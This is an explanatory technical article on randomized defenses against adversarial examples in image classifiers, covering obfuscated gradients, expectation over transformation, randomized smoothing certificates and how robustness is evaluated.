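# Stochastic Gradients and False Robustness in Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Examples

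## What is a randomized defense, and how is its robustness measured?

A randomized defense adds a random step each time a machine-learning model runs, to protect the model against adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gets it wrong. A typical randomized defense resizes a photograph by a random amount before the model processes it. Two runs on the same photograph can then give different outputs, and an attacker cannot predict the exact computation. Several such defenses appeared in 2018 with impressive test results, but other researchers defeated the best-known ones within months. Most of this work concerns image classifiers.

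### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and outputs a score for each label on a fixed list. Its answer is the label with the highest score. The image is a list of numbers, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 numbers.

Training uses a loss, $L(f(x), y)$, to measure how wrong the scores are, where $y$ is the correct label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label, so it is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and changes the weights so that the loss falls. The same procedure can compute the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. Its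 entries, one per colour value, give the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image so that the loss rises.

The term "adversarial examples" for such images comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible change to a test image could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained this with a linear model. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$. Shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score will raise it by $\epsilon m n$. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 inputs, so with weights of average size 0.1 and a shift of about 0.03 per input, the score rises by more than 9, although no single pixel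 has changed much. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same effect. In their best-known example, a change of 0.007 per value, the smallest step the image format can record, made GoogLeNet classify a panda as a gibbon. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the network's confidence in the gibbon as 99.3 percent.

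That network dates from 2014, but researchers are still studying the problem. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) states its result in its title, and convolutional networks are a very common design for image models.

### The perturbation budget

Without a limit on the change, the attacker could replace the image of the panda with one of a gibbon. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore count $x'$ as an adversarial example only if the classifier gets it wrong and its distance from the natural input $x$ is at most $\epsilon$. This $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured.

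The most common choice is the maximum norm, written $\ell_\infty$, with a budget of 8/255. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one step is 1/255 when the values are rescaled to the range 0 to 1. The attacker can therefore move each value by at most 8 steps in either direction, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Only the largest change counts, so the attacker may alter all 150,528 values at once. The Euclidean norm, $\ell_2$, instead limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to one value leaves less budget for the others.

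These norms are a crude measure of what people notice. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible but produces a large Euclidean distance. Carlini and colleagues concede that the setting is artificial but argue that a model that fails in it will almost certainly fail against a less constrained attacker too.

### Projected gradient descent

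The fastest attack takes a single step. It computes $\nabla_x L$ once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every colour value by the full $\epsilon$ in that direction. But the gradient describes the loss only close to $x$, and it may point in a different direction after a full-size step.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. In the maximum norm its update is

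$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y)\right)\right).$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the edge of the allowed range, and implementations also clip values to the interval from 0 to 1. With $\alpha = 2/255$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$, a pixel that starts at its original value reaches the edge in four steps if its gradient keeps the same sign, and reverses direction whenever the sign changes. The attack usually starts from a random point within the allowed range, and a careful attacker repeats it from several such points.

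The loss has many local peaks, so this climbing might not be expected to work. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs ended at different places with very similar losses. From this, the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though isolated higher peaks might exist. Their evidence came from ordinary networks, where each input has one gradient.

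### Where the randomness enters

A randomized defense replaces a classifier $f(x)$ with $f(x;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for everything random in the computation and the defender draws it afresh at each use. For a fixed $\theta$, $f(x;\theta)$ is an ordinary classifier with an ordinary gradient, but each new draw gives a slightly different classifier.

Randomized defenses most often randomize the input. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) writes this case as $f(t_\theta(x))$, where a random transformation $t_\theta$ alters the image and a fixed network $f$ classifies the result. The transformation may crop the image, rotate it or add noise. Other defenses randomize the activations, the intermediate values inside the network. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, sets some of them to zero at random. *On the Security of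 Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) also describes adding noise to the weights of a trained network and picking a network at random from a pool for each test input.

A pool of networks might help because a perturbation made for one network may miss another. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) found that networks with the same architecture, training process and test accuracy had adversarial examples in quite different places if their training had started from different random weights. Sharad and colleagues describe the general hope behind all these designs, that an attacker must find a single perturbation that works for most values of $\theta$, which should be harder than finding one that fools a fixed model. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues,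 2020) treats attack and defense as a game and argues that some randomized classifier can outperform any deterministic one.

Defenses also differ in how many random draws they use for each answer. Some draw $\theta$ once, run the network once and return the label. Others combine many draws by majority vote or averaging. One cropping defense averages the network's predictions over 30 random crops, and region-based classification takes a vote over 10,000 points sampled from a small cube around the image. According to the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, one draw is enough when the transformations vary little, while the most heavily randomized defenses use 500 or more. A defense that uses one draw can give the same image different labels on consecutive queries. Using 500 draws makes such changes rare but requires 500 runs of the network for each answer.

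### What the attacker knows

Any robustness figure assumes a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, powers and knowledge. A white-box attacker has the architecture, the weights and the details of the defense. A query-only attacker, often called "black-box", can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Such an attacker can still estimate a gradient by slightly changing one input value at a time, but Mucsányi and colleagues count 120,001 queries for one estimate on a 200-by-200 colour image.

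Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, assume that a white-box attacker facing a randomized defense knows the distribution of $\theta$ but not the value the defender will draw. Carlini and colleagues justify this by analogy with cryptography, where everyone may know the algorithm but the key stays secret. A proper secret must be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying. Fresh randomness meets both conditions, but a single random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

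The attacker thus commits to a perturbation $\delta$ before the draw. If $F(x;\theta)$ is the label that the defense returns, its robust accuracy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \Pr_{\theta}\left[F(x+\delta;\theta)=y\right]\right].$$

The minimum is outside the probability, so the attacker must choose a perturbation without seeing the random draw. For example, a defense might pick one of two models with equal chance, where one perturbation fools only the first model and another fools only the second. An attacker who could see the draw would always succeed, but one who knows only the odds would succeed half the time, unless a third perturbation fools both models.

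In a weaker setting, which Sharad and colleagues call gray-box, the attacker knows the network but is unaware of the defense. In their experiments, adding randomness to an existing defense improved its results in that setting, but attacks adapted to the defense defeated all three randomized defenses they tried. More randomness did force those attacks to use more iterations or larger perturbations, which they regard as a limited benefit. Athalye and colleagues would not count extra iterations at all. They see no gain in robustness if two defenses fall to the same perturbations but one takes ten seconds to attack and the other takes one second. Their measure is better for a white-box attacker with time to prepare, although Sharad and colleagues are right that extra iterations can matter when the attack must run in real time.

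### Counting random answers

For a deterministic classifier, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly under attack. A randomized defense can classify the same perturbed image correctly on one random draw and incorrectly on the next, so the evaluator has to choose how to count such images, and that choice can change whether the defense is judged robust.

Suppose a perturbed image gets the same wrong label on 60 percent of draws and the correct label on the rest. Sharad and colleagues average over repeated runs, so this image counts as 0.4 of a correct answer. Gao and colleagues take a majority vote over 500 draws, which would almost certainly be wrong. As a strict test of their own attack, Athalye and colleagues required ten wrong answers out of ten. The probability of that here is $0.6^{10}$, about 0.6 percent, so the attack would nearly always count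 as a failure. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who resubmits the same image and needs to succeed only once. The defense holds over ten tries with probability $0.4^{10}$, about one in ten thousand.

Papers also differ in which inputs they count when computing robust accuracy, so two papers can report different figures for the same model under the same attack. Gao and colleagues count only the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. In a toy problem from their paper, an undefended classifier is right on 84.1 percent of clean inputs and has a robust accuracy of 59.4 percent by this definition, but only 50 percent if all inputs are counted.

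### Obfuscated gradients

Robust accuracy is a model's accuracy under the worst perturbation within the budget, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. Evaluators instead run an attack such as PGD and report the model's accuracy on the perturbed inputs. This figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weaker attack gives a looser bound.

An adversarial example exists whenever the classifier mislabels some input within the perturbation budget, and using the gradient is only one way to search for it. If a defense disrupts the gradient but leaves the labels unchanged, PGD fails even though the adversarial examples remain and a better search could find them.

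Athalye and colleagues introduced the term obfuscated gradients for gradients that a defense, by its design, makes useless to an attacker, and they distinguished three kinds:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect, usually because some step of the defense has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns a pixel value of 0.66 into the string 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel normally leaves the string as it is, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA): run the step as it is, and substitute a smooth stand-in when computing gradients.
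- **Stochastic gradients** come from randomness when the model is used. Each evaluation has its own $\theta$ and hence its own gradient, and an attack that relies on one sample misjudges the direction. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over several draws.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from defenses that run a network many times in a loop, for instance to clean up the image before classifying it. The gradient is then a product of very many factors. A hundred factors of 0.9 already multiply to less than 0.00003, and factors above 1 blow up in the same way. Athalye and colleagues got round this by changing variables so that the gradient need not pass through the loop, or by BPDA.

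Randomized defenses cause stochastic gradients by construction, but a single defense can obfuscate gradients in more than one way. For example, one defense that Athalye and colleagues attacked rebuilds the image from small patches of other images. The rebuilding is both random and non-differentiable, so they had to combine EOT with BPDA.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined the defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, to find out how common obfuscated gradients were. It covered the nine papers that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, leaving out two with provable guarantees and one that argued only for security against attackers limited to querying the model. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of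 these completely and one partly, each under the threat model set in the defense's own paper. Accuracy on the six fell to between 0 and 9 percent, while Defense-GAN, the partly broken one, kept 55 percent on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. One of the six was proposed as a way of detecting adversarial examples and was not intended as a defense.

The two papers whose defenses held up both used adversarial training, which trains the network to classify adversarial examples correctly. Neither used randomness at test time. The stronger defense, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, at a budget of 0.031 (8/255, rounded). Weak evaluations continued after 2018. Carlini and colleagues wrote a year later that most newly proposed defenses were still quickly broken, and Gao and colleagues described further stochastic defenses whose inventors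 had unintentionally tested them with weak attacks.

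## What decision boundary does a randomized classifier have?

An ordinary classifier divides the space of images into regions, one for each label, and its decision boundary is where the regions meet. A randomized defense has a different boundary for every draw of $\theta$, so an evaluator needs a description that does not depend on one draw. The natural one is the probability of each label,

$$p_y(x) = \Pr_{\theta}\left[F(x;\theta)=y\right].$$

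*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) defines a randomized classifier as a function that assigns each input a probability distribution over labels and outputs a label sampled from it. A deterministic classifier is the special case in which each distribution puts all its probability on one label.

Nobody can compute $p_y(x)$ exactly for a neural network, but a white-box attacker can estimate it by running the defense repeatedly. With 1,000 runs the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points.

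### Three rules for averaging

Combining the randomized classifier's outputs over all values of $\theta$ with a fixed rule gives a deterministic classifier. Its boundary is the expected decision boundary, which depends on the rule.

Majority vote returns the label with the largest $p_y(x)$ and ignores how confident each draw was. The alternatives average the network's scores before choosing a label. A network first outputs raw scores, called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. A defense can average the softmax probabilities or the logits:

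$$\arg\max_y\, p_y(x), \qquad \arg\max_y\, \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\operatorname{softmax}(f(x;\theta))_y\right], \qquad \arg\max_y\, \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[f(x;\theta)_y\right].$$

These can give three different answers for one image. Suppose a defense has four equally likely settings and the network produces these scores:

| Setting | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Softmax (cat, dog, fox) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
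| 1 | 4, 3, 0 | 0.72, 0.27, 0.01 | cat |
| 2 | 4, 3, 0 | 0.72, 0.27, 0.01 | cat |
| 3 | 0, 6, 0 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | dog |
| 4 | 0, 0, 16 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | fox |
| Average | 2, 3, 4 | 0.36, 0.38, 0.26 | |

The vote returns "cat", which wins two of the four settings. Averaged softmax returns "dog", which is a fairly strong second in those two settings and clearly wins the third. Averaged logits return "fox" because of a single extreme score. Softmax caps each setting's contribution at 1, but logits have no cap.

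*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) compared the rules on a defense that applies a random sequence of image transformations, using a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Majority vote had poor accuracy on clean images and averaged logits had poor robustness, so the paper used averaged softmax. Other designs do not aggregate. *ATHENA* (2020), which combines many weak defenses, uses one randomly chosen member as its baseline, since that member's expected performance is the average over all members. An attacker can also build a loss from any of these averages, as a later section describes.

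### A blurred boundary in one dimension

The simplest possible case already shows most of what randomness does. Let the input be a single number $x$, let the classifier be $\operatorname{sign}(x)$, and let the defense add Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $s$ before classifying. The probability of the label $+1$ is

$$p_{+1}(x) = \Pr[x+\theta>0] = \Phi(x/s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This probability is above one half exactly when $x$ is positive. The expected boundary therefore stays at zero, where the undefended classifier had it.

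Suppose an input at $x=0.5s$ has the correct label $+1$. The undefended classifier always gets it right, but a single noisy draw is wrong 31 percent of the time, because $\Phi(0.5)$ is 0.69. If an attacker shifts the input by $0.6s$, to $x=-0.1s$, it crosses the boundary and the undefended classifier always gets it wrong, but a single noisy draw is still right 46 percent of the time.

A vote over many draws reduces the ambiguity. If a coin toss settles ties, a vote at $-0.1s$ is wrong about 79 percent of the time with 100 draws and about 99 percent of the time with 1,000. At $0.5s$, a vote of 100 draws is wrong less than once in ten thousand tries.

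The noise turns the sharp step into a gradual slope whose middle is still at zero. An evaluator who scores one draw per image would see accuracy under attack rise from 0 to 46 percent at the shifted point and might call that robustness. But the noise also causes errors on the other side of the boundary, and the boundary the attacker must cross has not moved. Gao and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their own toy problem, in which a vote over noisy sign classifiers converges to the undefended classifier as the number of draws grows.

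### When averaging moves the boundary

The boundary did not move because it was a single point and the noise was symmetric around zero. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) prove in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that the same holds in any number of dimensions if a two-class classifier is linear and the noise is Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. A majority vote over the noise then gives exactly the original classifier, because noise centred on one side of a flat boundary always has more than half its probability mass on that side.

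Noise with a nonzero mean moves the boundary. In the toy problem of Gao and colleagues, the noise has mean 1, so the majority vote of $\operatorname{sign}(x+\theta)$ changes label at $x=-1$ instead of 0. After training on the noisy data, the classifier subtracts 1 from its input, and the boundary returns to 0.

Symmetric noise also moves a boundary that is not flat. Suppose a classifier returns one label on the strip from $-t$ to $t$ and another label everywhere else. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the edges of a strip with $t=0.7\sigma$ move inward to about $\pm 0.27\sigma$. If $t$ is below about $0.67\sigma$, less than half of the noisy inputs land in the strip even when the noise is centred on it, so the vote never returns the strip's label and the strip disappears.

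This changes the classifier itself, which is why people hoped randomness would help. Sitawarin and colleagues describe the idea as smoothing away the winding parts of the boundary, where adversarial examples often lie. Averaging removes the thin strip if it is a pocket of wrong answers near a correctly classified image, but it removes a thin strip of right answers just as easily. Whether the new boundary is better therefore depends on the shapes that the network has learned.

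### Randomized smoothing

For Gaussian noise and majority vote, it is possible to prove how far the expected boundary must be from a given input. This method is called randomized smoothing. It starts from any base classifier $f$, which returns a label, and defines a smoothed classifier

$$g(x) = \arg\max_y\ \Pr_{\varepsilon}\left[f(x+\varepsilon)=y\right], \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

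So $g$ is the majority-vote classifier of a randomized defense that adds Gaussian noise to the input. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most likely label at $x$ and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ returns the same label at $x+\delta$ for every perturbation $\delta$ whose Euclidean norm is below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

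With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.64. The theorem holds for any $f$, including networks of any size or design.

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels, where $p_B=1-p_A$ and the radius becomes $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the centre of the noise cloud from $x$ to $x+\delta$. Many base classifiers would return the label $A$ with probability $p_A$ at $x$, and the question is which of them loses most of that probability when the cloud moves. By an argument from hypothesis testing, the worst one is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$. Its probability of returning $A$ falls to

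$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The one-dimensional example is exactly this worst case. At $x=0.5s$ the formula gives a radius of $0.5s$, which is the true distance to the boundary.

No radius larger than $R$ can be proved from the two probabilities alone, because a linear classifier with the same probabilities would change its answer just outside $R$. For a particular network, the true distance to the boundary can be much greater. In the strip example with $t=0.61\sigma$ and $x$ at the centre, about 54 percent of draws return the outer label, so the certified radius is only $0.1\sigma$, although the vote returns that label everywhere.

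Implementations often replace $p_B$ with its upper limit $1-p_A$, which simplifies the statistics but can shrink the certified radius when there are many labels. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the simplified formula certifies nothing once $p_A$ is one half or less, while the full formula still can. For example, if $p_A$ is 0.45 and $p_B$ is 0.2, the full formula gives a radius of 0.18 at $\sigma=0.5$.

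### What the certificate covers

The guarantee is that $g$'s label is constant within the radius. The label may still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that $g$ classifies correctly with a radius of at least some chosen $r$.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the base network $f$ remains as easy to fool as before. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026), which extends smoothing to models with random outputs, lists this as a key limitation. The method is no use where the smoothed predictor must match the original, as in physics simulations. The certificate also does not cover a single noisy draw, which at $p_A=0.9$ differs from the smoothed classifier's label one time in ten. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues prove a weaker bound for single draws, showing that moving the input by a distance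 $a$ changes the probability of any label by at most $2\Phi(a/2\sigma)-1$. For a move of $0.6\sigma$ the bound is 24 percentage points, and in the one-dimensional example the probability fell by 23.

The vote requires many draws because a certificate needs a high-confidence lower bound on $p_A$. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues uses 100 draws to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to bound its probability. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. The procedure allows a 0.1 percent chance of a false certificate. At that confidence, ten draws that all agree give a lower bound of 0.501, so the certified radius is only $0.003\sigma$. The radius is $1.5\sigma$ with 100 unanimous draws and $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000.

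Predicting a label without a certificate is much faster. On ImageNet, 100 draws took 0.15 seconds per image, compared with 110 seconds for certification. But unlike the ideal $g$, the finite vote is vulnerable to an attacker who chooses a perturbation inside the certified radius that brings the probabilities of the two leading labels close to one half each. The predictor will then abstain most of the time.

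Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5 and 37 percent at radius 1. Accuracy on clean images fell to 67 and 57 percent respectively, because more noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. These radii are small compared with the perturbations in the previous section. Changing all 150,528 values of an image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 12. A Euclidean radius of 1 guarantees robustness in the maximum norm only up to $1/\sqrt{150528}$, about two-thirds of a colour step.

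### Certified smoothing in 2025 and 2026

The amount of computation required is still the main obstacle, and much recent work tries to reduce it. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with 100,000 draws each would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours. They train a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image, then use a held-out set of images to choose how much to subtract from its predictions so that the radius is safe with high probability. One pass through this network replaces up to 10,000 noisy passes, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing. After about 100,000 queries, the method has saved as much computation as the training used. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) approximates the effect of the noise analytically, and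 reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing with certification nearly ten times faster.

Some of the reduction in computation comes from weakening the guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the certification step with one network pass, but its guarantee holds only on average over inputs. In expectation, at most 5 percent of future inputs would be approved even though an attack had changed their label. At radius 0.14 on ImageNet, standard smoothing certified 70 percent of inputs with 2,000 passes. This method certified 56 percent with 51 passes, 50 of which are noisy passes that choose the label by vote.

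Other researchers have improved the certified radius or extended certificates to other kinds of models. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) gives each pixel its own noise level and reports relative gains in certified accuracy of up to 182.6 percent at large radii. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) removes the noise with an image-generating model before a standard classifier labels the image. Using five votes instead of one raised its certified accuracy but lowered its accuracy on clean images. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies models that take an image and text together, but only against changes to the image.

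Progress is also hard to measure. Researchers usually report the average certified radius over a test set, but Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can make this average arbitrarily large. Existing training methods raised it by improving robustness on easy images while robustness on hard ones fell. Sun, Mao and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of $p_A$ across images.

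The main competitors to smoothing are networks built so that their output can change only slowly with the input, which gives deterministic certificates from one pass. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters and reached 41.2 percent certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 36/255 (about 0.14) and 22.4 percent at radius 1. Smoothing gets 56 percent at the smaller radius in Zargarbashi and colleagues' experiments, and it had already reached 37 percent at radius 1 in 2019. The comparison is loose because the architectures and confidence levels differ, but smoothing still achieves higher certified accuracy, using thousands of passes.

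### Counting a successful attack

Most randomized defenses come without a certificate, so evaluators must attack them and count successes. The table gives the chance that an input is considered broken under each of the four counts from the previous section (one draw, a majority vote, ten wrong answers out of ten, and at least one wrong answer in ten). The inputs are the untouched point at $0.5s$ in the one-dimensional example and two attacked versions of it.

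| Way of counting | $x=0.5s$ (clean) | $x=-0.1s$ | $x=-1.5s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 31% | 54% | 93% |
| Vote of 1,000 draws | about 0% | 99% | about 100% |
| Ten out of ten | 0.001% | 0.2% | 50% |
| At least once in ten | 97.5% | over 99.9% | about 100% |

Only the vote separates the clean input from the one just past the boundary. Requiring ten errors out of ten gives the defense credit for nearly every input in the blurred zone, and even an input well past the boundary counts as broken only half the time. Requiring at least one error in ten counts a clean input as almost certainly broken, so a success rate measured this way means little unless the evaluator also reports the same count for clean images. This criterion is relevant when an attacker can submit one image repeatedly, which a later section covers.

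With more than two labels, the one-draw count and the vote can disagree even on a heavily damaged input. If the correct label has probability 0.4 and three wrong labels have 0.2 each, a single draw is wrong 60 percent of the time, but a vote over many draws is right. The one-draw and vote figures describe different defenses, so one can't be substituted for the other.

Sitawarin and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, on their random-transformation defense, which had 89 percent accuracy on clean images. When they saved the attacked images and classified them again in ten fresh runs, average accuracy was 85.5 percent. Accuracy fell to 77.3 percent when they counted an image as broken if the defense had misclassified it even once during the attack. The gap arises because AutoAttack usually stops working on an image at the first wrong answer. That is sensible for a deterministic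 model, but a random model may misclassify an image by chance even though the image is still on the correct side of the boundary.

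## Why does one gradient sample mislead an attack, and why does averaging help?

An attacker who wants to move an image across the expected decision boundary needs to know which change raises the loss on average over $\theta$. Unmodified PGD computes the gradient only for the single $\theta$ that the randomized defense draws at that step. This misleads the attack more when the gradient varies more from draw to draw.

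### The mean and the noise

Write $g(\theta)=\nabla_x L(f(x;\theta),y)$ for the gradient from one draw, and split it into its mean and a remainder:

$$g(\theta)=\mu+n(\theta),\qquad \mu=\mathbb{E}_\theta[g(\theta)],\qquad \mathbb{E}_\theta[n(\theta)]=0.$$

The mean $\mu$ is the same for every draw of $\theta$, but the noise $n(\theta)$ changes each time. The attacker has to choose the perturbation before the defender draws $\theta$, so only $\mu$ is useful.

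In the maximum norm, PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. If an entry's mean is 0.1 of its standard deviation and the noise is normal, a single sample has the right sign with probability $\Phi(0.1)$, or 54 percent, barely better than chance. Averaging $m$ independent samples keeps the mean the same and divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{m}$, so the probability rises to $\Phi(0.1\sqrt{m})$.

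| Samples averaged | Right sign | Share of the ideal gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% |
| 25 | 69% | 38% |
| 100 | 84% | 68% |
| 400 | 98% | 95% |

The last column uses the same ratio for every entry and treats the loss as linear over one step. Each wrong sign then cancels the gain from a right one, so a step with a fraction $p$ of the signs right achieves $2p-1$ of the gain from a step with all of them right.

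Under the same assumptions, a step along the sign of $g(\theta)$ raises the loss for that $\theta$ about 100 times as much as it raises the average loss, because nearly all of the step exploits features of one draw that the next draw won't share. An attacker who checks the result with the same $\theta$ will therefore think the attack is working, but the defense will classify the image correctly on a fresh draw.

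Sitawarin and colleagues measured this spread on their random-transformation defense in three ways: the variance of the gradient samples, the cosine similarity between each sample and the mean, and the percentage of matching signs. The three measures were highly correlated, and the strongest attacks had the lowest variance. Besides averaging, some losses and optimizers also help reduce the variance, as a later section describes.

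The normal assumption matters most for single samples, since averages of many independent samples are close to normal even when the samples are not. If an entry of the gradient is $-1$ on 90 percent of draws and $+20$ on the rest, its mean is $+1.1$, but a single sample has the wrong sign 90 percent of the time. An average of 20 samples has the right sign 88 percent of the time.

### Where the averaging method came from

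Expectation over transformation began as a way to fool cameras. Adversarial images often stopped working when someone photographed them from another angle or in different light. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, treated the change of viewpoint as a random transformation $t$ and looked for a single image that would fool the classifier under nearly all of them. With $y'$ as the label that the attacker wants, they maximized

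$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\log P(y'\mid t(x'))\right]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[d(t(x'),t(x))\right].$$

The first term is the average log-probability of the wrong label. The second penalizes visible change, where $d$ is a distance in a colour space that roughly matches human perception and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

They first tested flat images, with random rescaling, rotation, shifts, brightness changes and noise. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they picked a wrong label at random, optimized the image to produce that label, and classified the result under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier returned the chosen wrong label 96.4 percent of the time and the correct one 0.9 percent of the time. For three-dimensional objects, they optimized the surface texture and averaged the loss over 40 random views at each step. Computing new views took a lot of processing,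 so they reused up to 80 percent of the batch from one step to the next. The 200 resulting textures produced the chosen label on 83.4 percent of simulated views.

Finally, they 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2. The attack on the baseball was less successful, with 59 photographs labelled espresso and 10 labelled correctly. A wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation, which suggests one way randomness might give real protection when the perturbation budget is fixed.

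A defense that resizes images at random poses the same problem as a moving camera, so Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used EOT against randomized defenses in their 2018 study. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the randomness need not be in the input. EOT gives the gradient of the expectation of any randomized function, so it also covers random activations, weights and choices of model.

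### Why the average gradient is the right one

The attacker wants to raise the average loss, $H(x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[L(f(x;\theta),y)]$. EOT relies on the claim that the gradient of this average equals the average of the sampled gradients, $\nabla H=\mu$.

To see why, change one entry $i$ of the image by a small amount $h$, and let $e_i$ be the vector with a 1 in that entry and 0 elsewhere. Then

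$$\frac{H(x+he_i)-H(x)}{h}=\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\frac{L(f(x+he_i;\theta),y)-L(f(x;\theta),y)}{h}\right].$$

This is exact for every $h$, because the difference of two averages is the average of the differences. As $h$ shrinks to zero, the left side becomes entry $i$ of $\nabla H$, and the fraction inside the brackets becomes entry $i$ of $g(\theta)$. The only delicate step is taking the limit inside the expectation. If $H$ is finite, three conditions are enough:

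- The distribution of $\theta$ does not depend on $x$.
- For almost every $\theta$, the loss is differentiable at $x$.
- Near $x$, the loss for each $\theta$ changes at a rate of at most $K(\theta)$, and $K(\theta)$ has a finite average.

If $\theta$ takes only finitely many values and the loss is differentiable for each, as with a pool of five smooth models, the result follows because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use the identity without stating conditions, and so do Tramèr and colleagues. This is harmless for most networks, because the usual building blocks have kinks but are differentiable almost everywhere and have bounded slopes.

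The identity fails for labels. In the one-dimensional example of the previous section, the defense returns the sign of $x+\theta$. For any one draw of $\theta$, a tiny change in $x$ almost never changes the label, so the derivative is zero, and averaging over draws still gives zero. But the probability of the label $+1$ is $\Phi(x/s)$, which has a slope of about $0.4/s$ at zero. The third condition fails because the label jumps, so its rate of change is not bounded. An attacker should therefore average the gradients of a loss computed from the network's scores, which change smoothly.

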